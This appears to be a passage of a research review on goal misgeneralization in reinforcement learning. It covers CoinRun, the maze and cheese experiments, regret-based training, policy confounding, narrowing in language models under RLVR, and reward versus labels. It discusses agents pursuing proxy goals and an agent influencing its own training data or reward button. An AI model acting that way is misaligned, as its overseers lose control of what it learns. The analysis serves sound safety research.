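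Razin and colleagues trained the controller by policy gradient, starting from K = 0 and repeatedly changing K in the direction that lowers the cost most steeply. They prove that each change is a combination of states the system visited during training, so the trained controller does nothing in any direction at right angles to all of those states. For example, if A and B are both the identity matrix, a state that starts on a line through zero stays on that line, so the controller learns nothing about other directions, however long training lasts.

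Other systems explore on their own. Take D = 5, and suppose that the undisturbed state moves from direction 1 to direction 2, then to 3, 4 and 5, and back to 1. Training always starts in direction 1. In the first run the controller does nothing, so the state tours all five directions. With the step size Razin and colleagues chose, one update is then enough to minimise the training cost. The new controller completely cancels the motion from direction 1. Their formulas also imply that from direction d it leaves uncancelled a fraction

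2(d − 1) / (H + D)

With a horizon of 5 steps, 20% of the motion remains when starting from direction 2, 40% from direction 3, 60% from direction 4 and 80% from direction 5. The controller has learned something about all four directions, although training never started from them and the controller could have minimized the training objective without learning this.

Squaring the largest of these fractions gives Razin and colleagues' general bound. Compared with a controller that handles the training start and does nothing in the other directions, the error from unfamiliar starts is at most

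4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

For D = 5 the values are as follows. The last column averages the squared fractions over the four unfamiliar directions.

| Horizon H | Bound on relative error | Average relative error after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| 45 | 0.026 | 0.012 |

Longer horizons help because the state visits every direction many times. On a single tour, a direction visited early affects more of the later costs than one visited late, so training corrects the early one more. Over nine tours, this difference hardly matters.

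The result differs from what happens in supervised regression. Suppose a linear predictor has more adjustable numbers than training examples, so that many settings fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero then finds the setting with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), because each update is a combination of training inputs and leaves the predictor at zero in directions that the inputs don't cover. The smallest optimal controller in Razin and colleagues' problem likewise does nothing in unfamiliar directions. Policy gradient doesn't find it, because its updates combine all the states along the trajectory and not just the starting states. For D = 5 and H = 5, the learned controller is better than the smallest optimal one, even though its squared norm is 2.2 rather than 1.

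The useful exploration also depended on the first controller being bad. If it had already cancelled the motion from direction 1, the state would never have reached the other directions, and training would have stopped with nothing learned about them.

It is less clear how common such helpful systems are. Razin and colleagues also considered a randomly generated A and proved that a single update gives some improvement from unfamiliar starts, on average. The guaranteed improvement is tiny because the proof requires a step size that shrinks extremely fast as the horizon grows. At D = 5 and H = 2, the largest permitted step guarantees only about 0.01%. Their experiments are better evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to the shifting system, since it also appears in nonlinear systems with neural-network controllers.

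None of this removes ambiguity about a goal, because the problem has only one goal. The cost function is fixed and known, and it correctly scores every state the system reaches. The starting states used in training leave open only how to act in other states to minimize that function. If a second cost function had given the same values in every state visited, the controller's experience could not have been evidence against it. The theorem therefore helps with the second step of the inference from classifiers to agents, where inductive bias picks a solution, but not with the question of proxy goals.

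### A coin that never moves

In basic CoinRun's training levels, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end give the same score for any sequence of actions. Even an agent that tried every sequence in every training level would have no evidence for one reward over the other.

This doesn't conflict with Schulte and Poupart's equation. The agent may know exactly what each action will achieve in each training state, but the equation doesn't identify which part of the state is responsible for the reward, and the agent's actions change its own position, not the coin's. In CoinRun, only the designer can create a situation that distinguishes the possible goals, but exploration could create one in a game where the agent could carry the coin to the middle of the level.

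Langosco and colleagues compare this with a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behavior. Several reward functions may fit everything the person does in the situations observed, so the observer has to see the person in other situations. An agent in training is in a similar position with respect to its own reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different proportions of the levels. When it was placed randomly in only 2% of levels, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end much less often, and larger proportions helped further. The team also estimated how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Even the agents that had never seen a misplaced coin in training picked it up more often than this, so training had given them a slight attraction to the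 coin, or at least some behaviour that favoured it.

Their maze experiment was less encouraging. In the original version, a mouse was trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner after the cheese was moved. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16 across runs. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

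Once the region is larger than a single square, many mazes distinguish the cheese from the corner, but some do little to train the mouse to seek the cheese. A mouse that heads for the corner and then looks around loses little reward when the cheese is two squares away, but loses all of it when the cheese is on the other side of the maze. A situation's contribution to learning the intended goal is proportional to how much reward the agent loses there by following the proxy, as well as to how often the situation occurs. Simply counting the distinguishing situations would therefore overestimate how quickly training succeeds. This probably explains much of the difference from CoinRun, where the 2% of altered levels could have the coin anywhere the agent could reach.

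### Why a good average is not enough

Both quantities appear in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem about rare distinguishing levels. They call a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a return under the intended goal that is more than C below the maximum.

If training only gets within ε of the best average return, and distinguishing levels make up no more than a share ε of the training levels, training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy and later falls more than βC short of the best average return, where β is the share of distinguishing levels after training.

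Suppose that distinguishing levels make up 0.1% of levels in training and 90% afterwards, and that C is 0.8. A policy can then be within 0.001 of optimal in training and still fall more than 0.72 short afterwards. A developer looking at the average training return could easily mistake the 0.001 gap for noise.

In the theory, the gap disappears if training is perfect (ε = 0) and the training set contains any distinguishing levels, because a policy that gives up return in one of them is then not optimal. Having few distinguishing levels is therefore a weaker form of underspecification than having none. The data still show which goal is meant, but ignoring that information lowers return too little for training to correct it. Training for substantially longer helped slightly in one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' environments.

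Their second theorem is about a different training objective, minimax expected regret. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. Training tries to minimize this regret when an adversary chooses the levels that make it largest for the current policy. If training comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the policy will also be within ε of optimal after training, whatever the new mixture of levels.

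The proof uses the theory's assumption that the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal, with zero regret, in every level. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of that minimum has at most ε regret on any mixture of levels, including the one it will meet after training. In the example, a policy within 0.001 of the minimum would be at most 0.001 short of optimal after training. A mouse that ignored the cheese would do badly against the adversary because the adversary would keep moving the cheese away from the corner.

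If the adversary is imperfect, the bound on regret grows in proportion to the adversary's shortfall. If the policy can't fully observe the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound has to allow for it. More importantly, the theorem applies only to the kinds of level the adversary can produce, so these must include every kind the agent will meet.

### Searching for levels where the agent falls short

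Practical methods only approximate such an adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them in three simulated mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so reaching the dish was a proxy for reaching the cheese. The third rewarded opening chests with keys. Its ordinary training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

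The standard method, domain randomization, draws training levels from a fixed mixture. The team varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. In the dish environment, about 1% was enough for the agents to pursue the cheese. In the other two environments, they still followed the proxy until the share reached roughly 10%. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so that figure isn't a safe rule of thumb.

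The first regret-based method, PLR⊥, keeps a collection of levels in which the current policy seems to have high regret and trains on those. The second, ACCEL, also makes random changes to these levels and keeps the promising results. Both methods generally found the rare distinguishing levels and used them far more often than they would have come up by chance. In the corner maze, all the regret-based versions learned to pursue the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer.

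Much depended on how well the methods estimated regret, because the best possible return in a level is normally unknown. One version calculated that return by solving each maze with a conventional algorithm. With these exact values, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three environments at every nonzero share the team tried. The other version used the highest return the agent had achieved in each level, which works only if the agent sometimes succeeds there.

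In the keys-and-chests maze, regret estimates often missed the levels that distinguish the two goals. Chests are scarce in those levels, and an agent that mostly collects keys rarely opens many of them by chance. Suppose a level offers a return of 3, but the agent has never got more than 1 and averages 1. Its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2, so the method treats the level as one where the agent has nothing left to learn. ACCEL with these estimates did worse than plain domain randomization in this environment. Its greater freedom to alter levels seems to have worsened the results by giving the biased estimates more influence over what the agent trained on.

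So the adversary depends on exploration too. It can put the agent in a maze where the cheese and the corner are far apart, but if the agent never reaches the cheese, it doesn't learn what it missed, and the estimator's output doesn't reflect it either.

Both methods also failed when the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels. PLR⊥ can replay only levels that have already turned up, and the edits in the main ACCEL experiments couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. With edits that could make this change, ACCEL sometimes prevented misgeneralization even when the original mixture had no distinguishing levels. This didn't require anyone to identify the proxy in advance, but it did require an editor that could move the cheese. That is progress over hand-picking levels, though the designer still chooses what can vary.

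### The same remedy for rare photographs

Supervised learning has a close counterpart to these methods. If 1% of the bird photographs show a bird in a street, a developer can give those photographs more weight, so that training penalizes a classifier more for relying on trees. Giving more training time to mazes with misplaced cheese does the same for an agent, so rare cases needn't make an agent's goal any more ambiguous than a classifier's features.

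Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this idea on agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings, and so are more like classifiers. They point out that the usual reweighting schemes require the developer to know the misleading cue in advance. They instead trained several value networks and selected recorded steps on which the networks disagreed about an action's advantage. A related method selected steps with large prediction errors.

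One dataset contained 6,000 maze episodes with the goal in the top right corner and 200 with it in a random place. Selective sampling matched the best performance of ordinary uniform sampling in half as many training steps. The final results were similar, so in this maze the method mostly saved time. In a small traffic simulation, a flashing tile showed when the car ahead had stopped, and obeying the tile instead of the traffic light was correct for 98% of the data. Training with uniform sampling eventually succeeded, but it took four times as long as it did without the tile. Selective sampling removed nearly all of the delay.

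The gains were larger in the racing game Enduro, where the screen again showed the previous action. Selective sampling raised the best reward by about 40%. Even with only 70% of the data, it beat uniform sampling on the full dataset, so collecting more recordings with the same imbalance would probably have been a poor use of effort.

Agents have one clear advantage over classifiers when training lacks a distinguishing situation. A simulator can generate a new maze with the cheese somewhere else and let the agent act in it. The developer of a classifier has to collect or produce new photographs, because reweighting only changes how much the existing examples count.

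Classifiers have their own advantage, because a label shows how far the classifier's answer is from the right one, while the best possible return in a maze may be unknown, as the failure with the keys and chests showed. A low return isn't a reliable sign of a problem either, since a maze with no route to the cheese always gives a low return, and training on it teaches nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an objective based on the worst return, without subtracting the best achievable one, can still allow goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little return to any agent. Gupta and colleagues note a similar weakness in choosing data by prediction error, since some errors come from noise that training can't remove.

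Both kinds of method also assume that the training signal is correct in the rare cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that distinguishing levels have a reliable reward, and compare this to the assumption in work on spurious correlations that labels are correct. The assumption is harmless when the goal is to reach a coin or a piece of cheese, because the same code gives the reward wherever the object is. A reward for a vaguer goal is most likely to be wrong in situations its designer didn't consider, which tend to be rare. A method that seeks out those situations would then train the agent more on the incorrect reward.

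## Can an agent's own behaviour create or preserve ambiguity about its goal?

In basic CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level because the designers put it there. An agent can also create this kind of correlation through its own behaviour. As its policy improves, it visits fewer kinds of situations, and two things that were unrelated when it acted randomly may start to occur together. Its training data can then be more ambiguous about its goal than a fixed set of recordings from the same environment.

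### A route that replaces a memory

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze, which has a green square and a purple square at the far end. The agent can always observe its location, but it sees a green or purple signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the square of that colour, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step.

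Early in training the agent wanders and may be in the upper row after either colour. Its location therefore doesn't indicate what the signal was, so it needs the signal to choose a square and learns to use it. Later it finds the quickest routes and settles on one for each colour, going up after green and down after purple. From then on, it is in the upper row only if the signal was green. Its location now predicts the reward as well as the signal does, so the network can stop using its memory of the signal without losing any return.

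The formal definition uses Φ(s) for the part of the state s that the network relies on, which in this case is the location. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch appears in the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward in those states sharing Φ(s) that the policy actually visits. The right side covers every state sharing Φ(s), visited or not. At the green square the left side is +1, because the settled policy never arrives there after a purple signal. The right side can be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

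This is consistent with Schulte and Poupart's equation, because the agent's full history meets the equation's condition, even though the agent's location alone doesn't. Once the network discards the signal, the signal has the same role as the athlete's injury had for the coach.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, and tested them in a version of the maze where ice in the middle slides the agent from one row into the other. Averaged over ten seeds, the return in the icy maze first rose along with the return in the ordinary maze, then fell as the policies settled. Agents moved by the ice could no longer choose the right square, although they could have reached the same positions in the ordinary maze.

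The team also fed the policy the same observations with the signal's colour switched, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. At first the switch made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps it had a large effect at the upper right corner, near the coloured squares. By 100,000 steps that effect had disappeared, while the signal's effect at the start of the maze had grown. So the agents had learned to use the signal where it mattered and then stopped using it there, though the reward never changed. This differs from CoinRun, where the training data never contained the evidence.

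More varied data reduced the problem. DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, kept performing well in the icy maze when the store held 100,000 experiences but got worse when it held only the latest 10,000. Making 10% of its actions random helped even with the small store. PPO agents also stayed reliable in the icy maze when 20% of their actions were replaced with random ones, but adding randomness wasn't enough in another of the team's environments.

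It is debatable whether this is a problem about goals, since ignoring the signal is a failure to use a feature and the reward was never ambiguous. But after the ice moves the agent, it still walks competently to a square, and on its usual routes its behaviour fits "go to the end of this row" as well as "go to the square of the signalled colour". Suau and colleagues give a hypothetical example that looks even more like a wrong goal. A robot fetches coffee and makes photocopies. One day something blocks its usual corridor to the coffee machine, so it goes through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy.

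In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, the share of distinguishing situations is a property of the training levels, which the developer can set, but in the T-Maze it depends on the agent's policy. For example, being in the upper row after a purple signal is a distinguishing situation. This happens often while the agent wanders, but almost never once it is good at the task.

Suau and colleagues tested three small gridworlds built to expose the effect, and they leave open how strong it is in realistic settings. They cite earlier reports of similar behaviour. Some Atari games are so predictable that an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves, and other agents have used a game's timer or background clouds as cues for what to do next.

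### Can learning from advantages break the habit?

Developers commonly use advantages instead of raw returns, usually to make training less noisy. Suau (2025) argues in *Breaking Habits* that advantages also help counteract policy confounding.

One example is a corridor of seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, with a key at the left end and a door at the right. The agent earns 1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without the key, and it loses 0.01 for every step. In training it always starts at position 2, so it has to go left for the key and then right to the door. It usually has the key by the time it reaches position 6, so it may learn to move right at that position without checking for the key. The test starts it at position 6 without the key.

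Suppose the critic, the network that estimates returns, uses only the location. Its estimate for position 6 is then an average over visits with and without the key. Suau proves that in such a case

advantage of (s, a) = (1 − p) × (Q(s, a) − average Q in the other cases)

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and p is how often that state and action occur among all visits to the location. A common success therefore has a small advantage, and a rare failure has a large negative one. His figures for going right at position 6 show how this changes as the policy improves.

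| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of being there without the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.168 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.018 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.000 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The expected return from going right is 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row. If an agent learns from raw returns, even its thousandth success therefore pushes it towards going right at full strength, and a failure doesn't push it back. If it learns from advantages, the successes soon have almost no effect. The two methods would give the same average update over infinitely many samples, so the benefit of using advantages comes from the finite batches used in practice, which may contain no visits without the key.

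Suau tested this with PPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, in the corridor, the T-Maze and the third gridworld from the earlier study. Agents trained on advantages performed well on and off their usual routes, while agents trained on raw returns did poorly once off those routes. Larger batches helped the raw-return agents in the corridor and the third gridworld but made little difference in the T-Maze.

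PPO normally uses advantages too, yet it failed in the earlier study. Suau hypothesizes that this happened because most implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes the effect of the (1 − p) factor. Agents he trained in the corridor with this rescaling failed the test, and those he trained without it passed. Agents trained with ordinary PPO may therefore still form these habits.

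Advantages may also help by making the data more varied. In the T-Maze, agents trained on advantages kept using several equally good routes, whereas the others settled on one for each colour. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of the weighting in the formula.

Neither effect helps with situations the agent never encounters. An advantage of −0.994 has no effect if the agent never reaches position 6 without the key. Advantages seem mainly to help an agent keep what it learned earlier, when its behaviour was still varied. Suau says they can mitigate policy confounding but don't guarantee that an agent will rely on the true causes. His theorem also assumes that the returns come at least partly from actual play, since a network that ignored the key would estimate the same return with or without it.

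### Fewer ways to solve a problem

Researchers can measure this narrowing outside gridworlds by studying language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

A calculation shows why this can reduce variety. Suppose a model uses one correct method in 30% of its attempts, another in 3%, and otherwise fails. Each correct method has an advantage of 0.67. In the simplest form of the algorithm, a method's score changes by its probability times its advantage, which is about 0.20 for the common method and 0.02 for the rare one. The common method's lead therefore grows, even though both methods earn the same reward.

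Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured the effect of reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. On Minerva, a set of harder problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. Making the trained model's sampling more random recovered only part of the loss.

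Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared models question by question before and after reinforcement learning. Within the allowed number of attempts, one small model solved 48 questions after training that it had not solved before, but failed on 175 that it had previously solved. In another run, on Olympiad problems, the number of newly solved questions fell from 13 to 5 between training steps 30 and 300, while the number no longer solved rose from 22 to 61.

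Their most relevant comparison for agents and classifiers used the same starting model and dataset for two kinds of training. Supervised training on written solutions maintained or increased the number of questions the model could solve on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning on the model's own answers reduced it on four. On Minerva, the reinforcement-trained model did better than the supervised one with a single attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but worse with 256 (55.2% against 66.9%, where the starting model had 63.2%). This suggests that self-produced data can narrow behaviour more than supplied data. But written solutions can also teach a model something it didn't know, and Yue and colleagues found that copying a stronger model's reasoning let a small model solve more problems. So the difference may not come only from who produced the data.

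*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs (2025)* objects to pass@k as a measure because it gives credit for correct answers reached by bad reasoning. When the paper also requires the reasoning to be correct, it finds gains from reinforcement learning at every k. But lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read each model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in one benchmark. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems from the untrained model and 23 of 25 from the trained one. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is very hard.

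Narrowing also isn't necessarily permanent. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training may first concentrate on likely answers and then, if it continues long enough, shift towards promising answers that were initially unlikely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the difficulty to problems for which the model samples no correct answer, since training then has no success to reinforce. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of eight attempts has less than a 1% chance of including a success. The paper proposes a curriculum as a remedy.

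These measurements support the claim that successful training often reduces the range of behaviour a model tries, but they provide little evidence about goals. The intended result in every case is a correct answer, and losing one way of reaching it doesn't give a model a different goal. The problems also come from a fixed list, so the model's answers don't affect which problem comes next, whereas the T-Maze agent's choices determine where it goes. Evidence about goals would require choosing a proxy, counting how often the training samples distinguish it from the intended goal, and checking whether that count falls as the return rises, which none of these studies did.

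Such a study would also need to examine results as well as the randomness of individual steps. In Wu and colleagues' tests, one model's next-word predictions became less certain on average, yet its final answers became much less varied. Training should largely narrow the answers in this way when a problem has one correct answer, but the result means that random-looking steps don't prove a model is still trying different things.

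### An agent that cuts down its forest

A natural response is to keep training the agent while it is in use, so that it can learn from distinguishing situations when they arise. Shah and colleagues tested this in Tree Gridworld, a 10-by-10 board that starts with ten trees. The agent earns 1 for each tree it chops, and it never stops learning or starts a new episode. Trees grow back, but more slowly when fewer remain. With n trees left, the chance of a new one at each step is

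r = max(r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

This gives a chance of about 0.29 with nine trees and 0.09 with one. With none, the chance falls to r_min, which was one in a million in the main experiment. The best policy therefore chops slowly when trees are scarce.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the board was usually full of trees. Its reward rose as it got better at chopping. Then it began to chop faster than the trees could grow back, and most of the 256 copies of the board it was training on lost all their trees, so it got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone, the forests recovered, and it settled into chopping readily only when at least seven trees were standing. In a version where r_min was zero, the agent also destroyed the forests, and they never grew back.

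The agent's early incompetence kept its goal ambiguous. While it was not yet skilled enough to use up the trees, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both required getting better at chopping. The two goals would have called for different behaviour on a nearly bare board, but such boards became common only once the agent was skilled enough to cause them.

Shah and colleagues conclude that an agent can pursue the wrong goal even if its training never ends, because all its past experience counts as training data and whatever it does next is a test. The reasoning is sound, but it applies to every learner, including a person in a new job. How much it matters depends on whether the learner can recover from its first mistakes. In the main experiment, continual training corrected the agent, but the use of 256 boards made this easier than it would be elsewhere. If all the boards had been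 bare, a tree would have grown on one of them about every 3,900 steps on average, compared with every million steps on a single board.

One could also reasonably object to calling this a wrong goal. The agent's reward was one point per tree throughout, and chopping sustainably is the best way to earn it. An agent that didn't yet know how regrowth worked might have cut down every tree while pursuing the right objective. Shah and colleagues can reply that their definition concerns behaviour, and that the agent could already chop at different speeds. But their test of capability is whether a little extra tuning would produce the intended behaviour, and this agent needed a long period of failure first. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an agent can learn too late than that this agent had a particular goal.

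The T-Maze shows another weakness of continual training. Those agents also never stopped learning, and further training removed their use of the signal. Continual training therefore helps only if the agent keeps encountering situations that distinguish between its possible goals and can recover from what it does in them. Unlike a classifier, an agent that knew about its own training could also have a reason to influence the data it learns from.

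### Predictors that change their own data

A predictor can also affect its future data once people act on its output. Suppose a bank uses a classifier to decide who gets a loan, and the classifier rejects everyone from one district because a few early borrowers there failed to repay. The bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so retraining on newer loans can't settle whether the district was a bad risk. The T-Maze agent lost its evidence about the signal in much the same way.

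Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call the general problem performative prediction. They judge a predictor with parameters θ on D(θ), the distribution of data that results from using it, rather than on a fixed distribution D, as is usual in supervised learning theory. For example, a navigation app that predicts a quick journey on one road may send so many drivers there that the prediction becomes false. Krueger and colleagues (2020) studied a related problem they call auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learning system changes the distribution of its own inputs.

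Agents still shape their data faster and more completely than predictors do. An on-policy agent affects almost every state it learns from, starting with its next step. The bank's classifier affects only which applicants receive loans, and its influence reaches the training data months later, if the bank retrains it at all. In the meantime, the bank could lend to a few rejected applicants at random, which would serve the same purpose as exploration.

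An agent's return includes later rewards, so training can reinforce an action because of the states it leads to. Ordinary supervised training takes its examples as given and doesn't reward a predictor for making future cases easier to predict. But a company that repeatedly tests versions of a recommender and keeps the one that holds users' attention longest may select one that changes what they want to watch.

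## Does a reward teach a goal in the way a label teaches a feature?

A situation that distinguishes the intended goal from other goals helps only if the training signal moves the network towards the intended one. A classifier's label and an agent's reward both change the network's weights through gradient descent, and neither describes a feature or a goal. But a label specifies the correct output, which a reward often doesn't do.

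### Three plans and one reward

Suppose a network chooses among three plans. It computes a score for each, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3))

Classifiers commonly end in this function, and lecture slides from MIT give it as an example of a policy for choosing among discrete actions.

If a label names plan c, training lowers the cross-entropy loss, −log p_c. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logits is p − y, where y is 1 for the labelled plan and 0 for the others. A step downhill therefore changes the logits in proportion to

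y − p

A policy gradient raises the expected reward instead. The agent tries a plan a, and training changes the logits in proportion to

(advantage of a) × (y_a − p)

where y_a is 1 for the plan it tried and 0 for the others. This is the label's update with the tried plan in the label's place, multiplied by that plan's advantage. So the agent in effect supplies its own label, and the reward determines how strongly training moves towards it, or away from it if the advantage is negative. Averaged over all the plans the agent might try, each plan's logit changes by its probability times its advantage. (The other terms cancel because advantages average to zero.)

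Suppose the agent chooses the three plans with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and that the first two earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0. The average reward is then 0.9.

| Plan | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Average update from the reward | Update from a label naming the first plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.8 |
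| Third | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.09 | −0.1 |

Training strengthens the second plan eight times as much as the first, although both receive the same reward. Most of the strengthening comes from the third plan's failures. Each time the agent tries the third plan, training lowers that plan's logit by 0.81 and raises the other two in proportion to how common they already are. The second plan's logit rises by 0.72 and the first's by 0.09. As failures become rare, the updates shrink, but they keep widening the second plan's lead. Training favoured the common method over the rare one for the same reason in the earlier example of a language model solving mathematics problems.

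If the first plan is the one the designers intended and the second serves a proxy goal, the reward strengthens the proxy because the agent already favours it. A label naming the intended plan would reverse that preference. But the designers can supply that label only if they know which plan is right, and they often use rewards because they find it easier to judge a result than to specify the actions that lead to it.

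The contrast depends on the tie. If only the first plan earned a reward, the average updates would be 0.09, −0.08 and −0.01, a tenth of the label's. In general, when only one output earns a reward, the average update has the same direction as the update from a label naming that output, but its size is proportional to how often the agent tries that output. A reward can therefore teach the same thing as a label in a distinguishing situation, though more slowly, provided that the agent sometimes does the right thing there.

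A label specifies an output but not the feature that should produce it. Suppose a classifier computes its logit for "bird" by adding one weight if a bird's shape is present and another if trees are present. If it gives a photograph of a bird in a tree a 60% probability of being a bird, the label "bird" raises both weights by 0.4. This would happen even if the classifier had relied only on shape and its weight for trees were zero. A reward changes the weights on an agent's features in the same way, except that the change is multiplied by the advantage. So neither signal determines which of these features the system should use, and a reward may not determine which output it should choose either.

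### How much a single result can teach

Information theory offers another way to compare the two signals. If an agent passes a fraction s of its episodes, learning whether it passed one of them provides on average

−s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s) bits

A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information on average, when the agent passes half the time. At a success rate of 1% it provides about 0.08 bits, and at 0.1% about 0.01. A label that picks out one of 1,000 equally likely classes provides about ten bits (log₂ 1,000). Pass-or-fail results therefore need at least ten episodes to identify one possibility among 1,000, which a single label can do.

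These numbers are upper limits, and they exaggerate the difference in practice. If a classifier already gives the right class a well-founded 99% probability and spreads the rest evenly, the label provides less than 0.2 bits. An agent may also receive a reward at every step, or a score with many possible values. Agents can also run many episodes, and a million results of half a bit each provide as much information as 50,000 labels of ten bits each.

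More importantly, the number of bits doesn't show what the information is about. The labels on a million photographs of animals in their usual surroundings may carry millions of bits without showing whether a classifier should rely on the animal or the background. Deciding between "get the coin" and "go right" takes only one bit in principle, and a single CoinRun level with the coin in the middle could provide it. In practice, training takes small steps, so it needs many such levels. So a low count doesn't by itself make an agent's goal more ambiguous than a classifier's features.

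Sparse rewards can change a network only gradually, so the result depends more on what the network did beforehand. For an agent that starts with random weights, that behavior comes mostly from inductive bias and luck. A language model already trained on a large part of the internet starts with far more learned behavior.

### Means that turn into ends

The three plans were single choices, but most agents act many times before a reward arrives. If training used only the raw return, a lucky jump and a pointless detour in the same successful episode would receive similar credit. Many methods therefore use a critic's estimates of future return, V, to judge each step separately:

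advantage ≈ reward + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

This lets training reinforce an action that earns nothing itself but leads to a state with a higher estimate. For example, an agent in a game might collect keys and earn 1 for each chest it opens. If it reliably uses every key it holds but still often misses keys, picking up a key earns nothing but raises the expected return by nearly 1, ignoring discounting, so its advantage is large. Opening a chest earns 1 but uses up a key, which lowers the expected future return by about 1, so its advantage is close to zero. Training therefore reinforces picking up keys much more than opening chests.

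Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in Keys and Chests, a maze game of this kind. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test levels the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while chests were still unopened. The detours earned no reward and lowered the agent's discounted return by delaying when it opened the chests.

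Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it learned this partly because keys come more often than rewards. They compare such proxies to people's interest in food and love. That interest helped people's ancestors reproduce, but most people don't pursue food and love for that reason.

The agent may not have represented keys as an end, since simply approaching any visible key would look much the same. No training level contained a useless key, so the reward left the goal ambiguous, just as labels can leave a feature ambiguous. But the rival goal arose in a way specific to agents, because any regular step on the way to a reward can become something an agent seeks. A classifier answers in one step, so it has no intermediate achievements that could become goals.

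The critic can introduce another ambiguity because it is a predictor trained to output a number, and its features can be underspecified just as a classifier's can. When Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of an image most affected the CoinRun critic's estimate, the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. The policy, or actor, learned from these estimates but acquired a different proxy, so it continued through the permeable wall instead of stopping where the critic's estimate was highest.

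A simple explanation is that training never required the actor and critic to agree beyond the wall. Reaching the coin ended the episode, so the actor never had to stop at the wall, and the critic never had to estimate the value of anything past it. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", and point out that an actor could go wrong in this way even if its critic had learned the true values. The closest equivalent among classifiers is one trained on another model's labels. Ordinary classifier training doesn't involve an intermediate model, so in this respect the analogy between features and goals probably understates how ambiguous goals are.

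### Could the goal be reward itself?

A reward signal is also something in the world, so an agent might come to pursue it directly. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against expecting this of agents trained with model-free policy gradient methods, the kind used to train the CoinRun agent. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

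In one of his examples, a trainer presses a button when a robot puts trash in a trash can. Each press makes the robot's recent decisions more likely in similar situations. The robot was recognising trash and picking it up, so those tendencies grow stronger. It may later discover what the button does, but it has never acted to get the button pressed, so training has not strengthened any tendency to do that. If the robot cares about clearing trash, it even has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing and lead to less cleaning.

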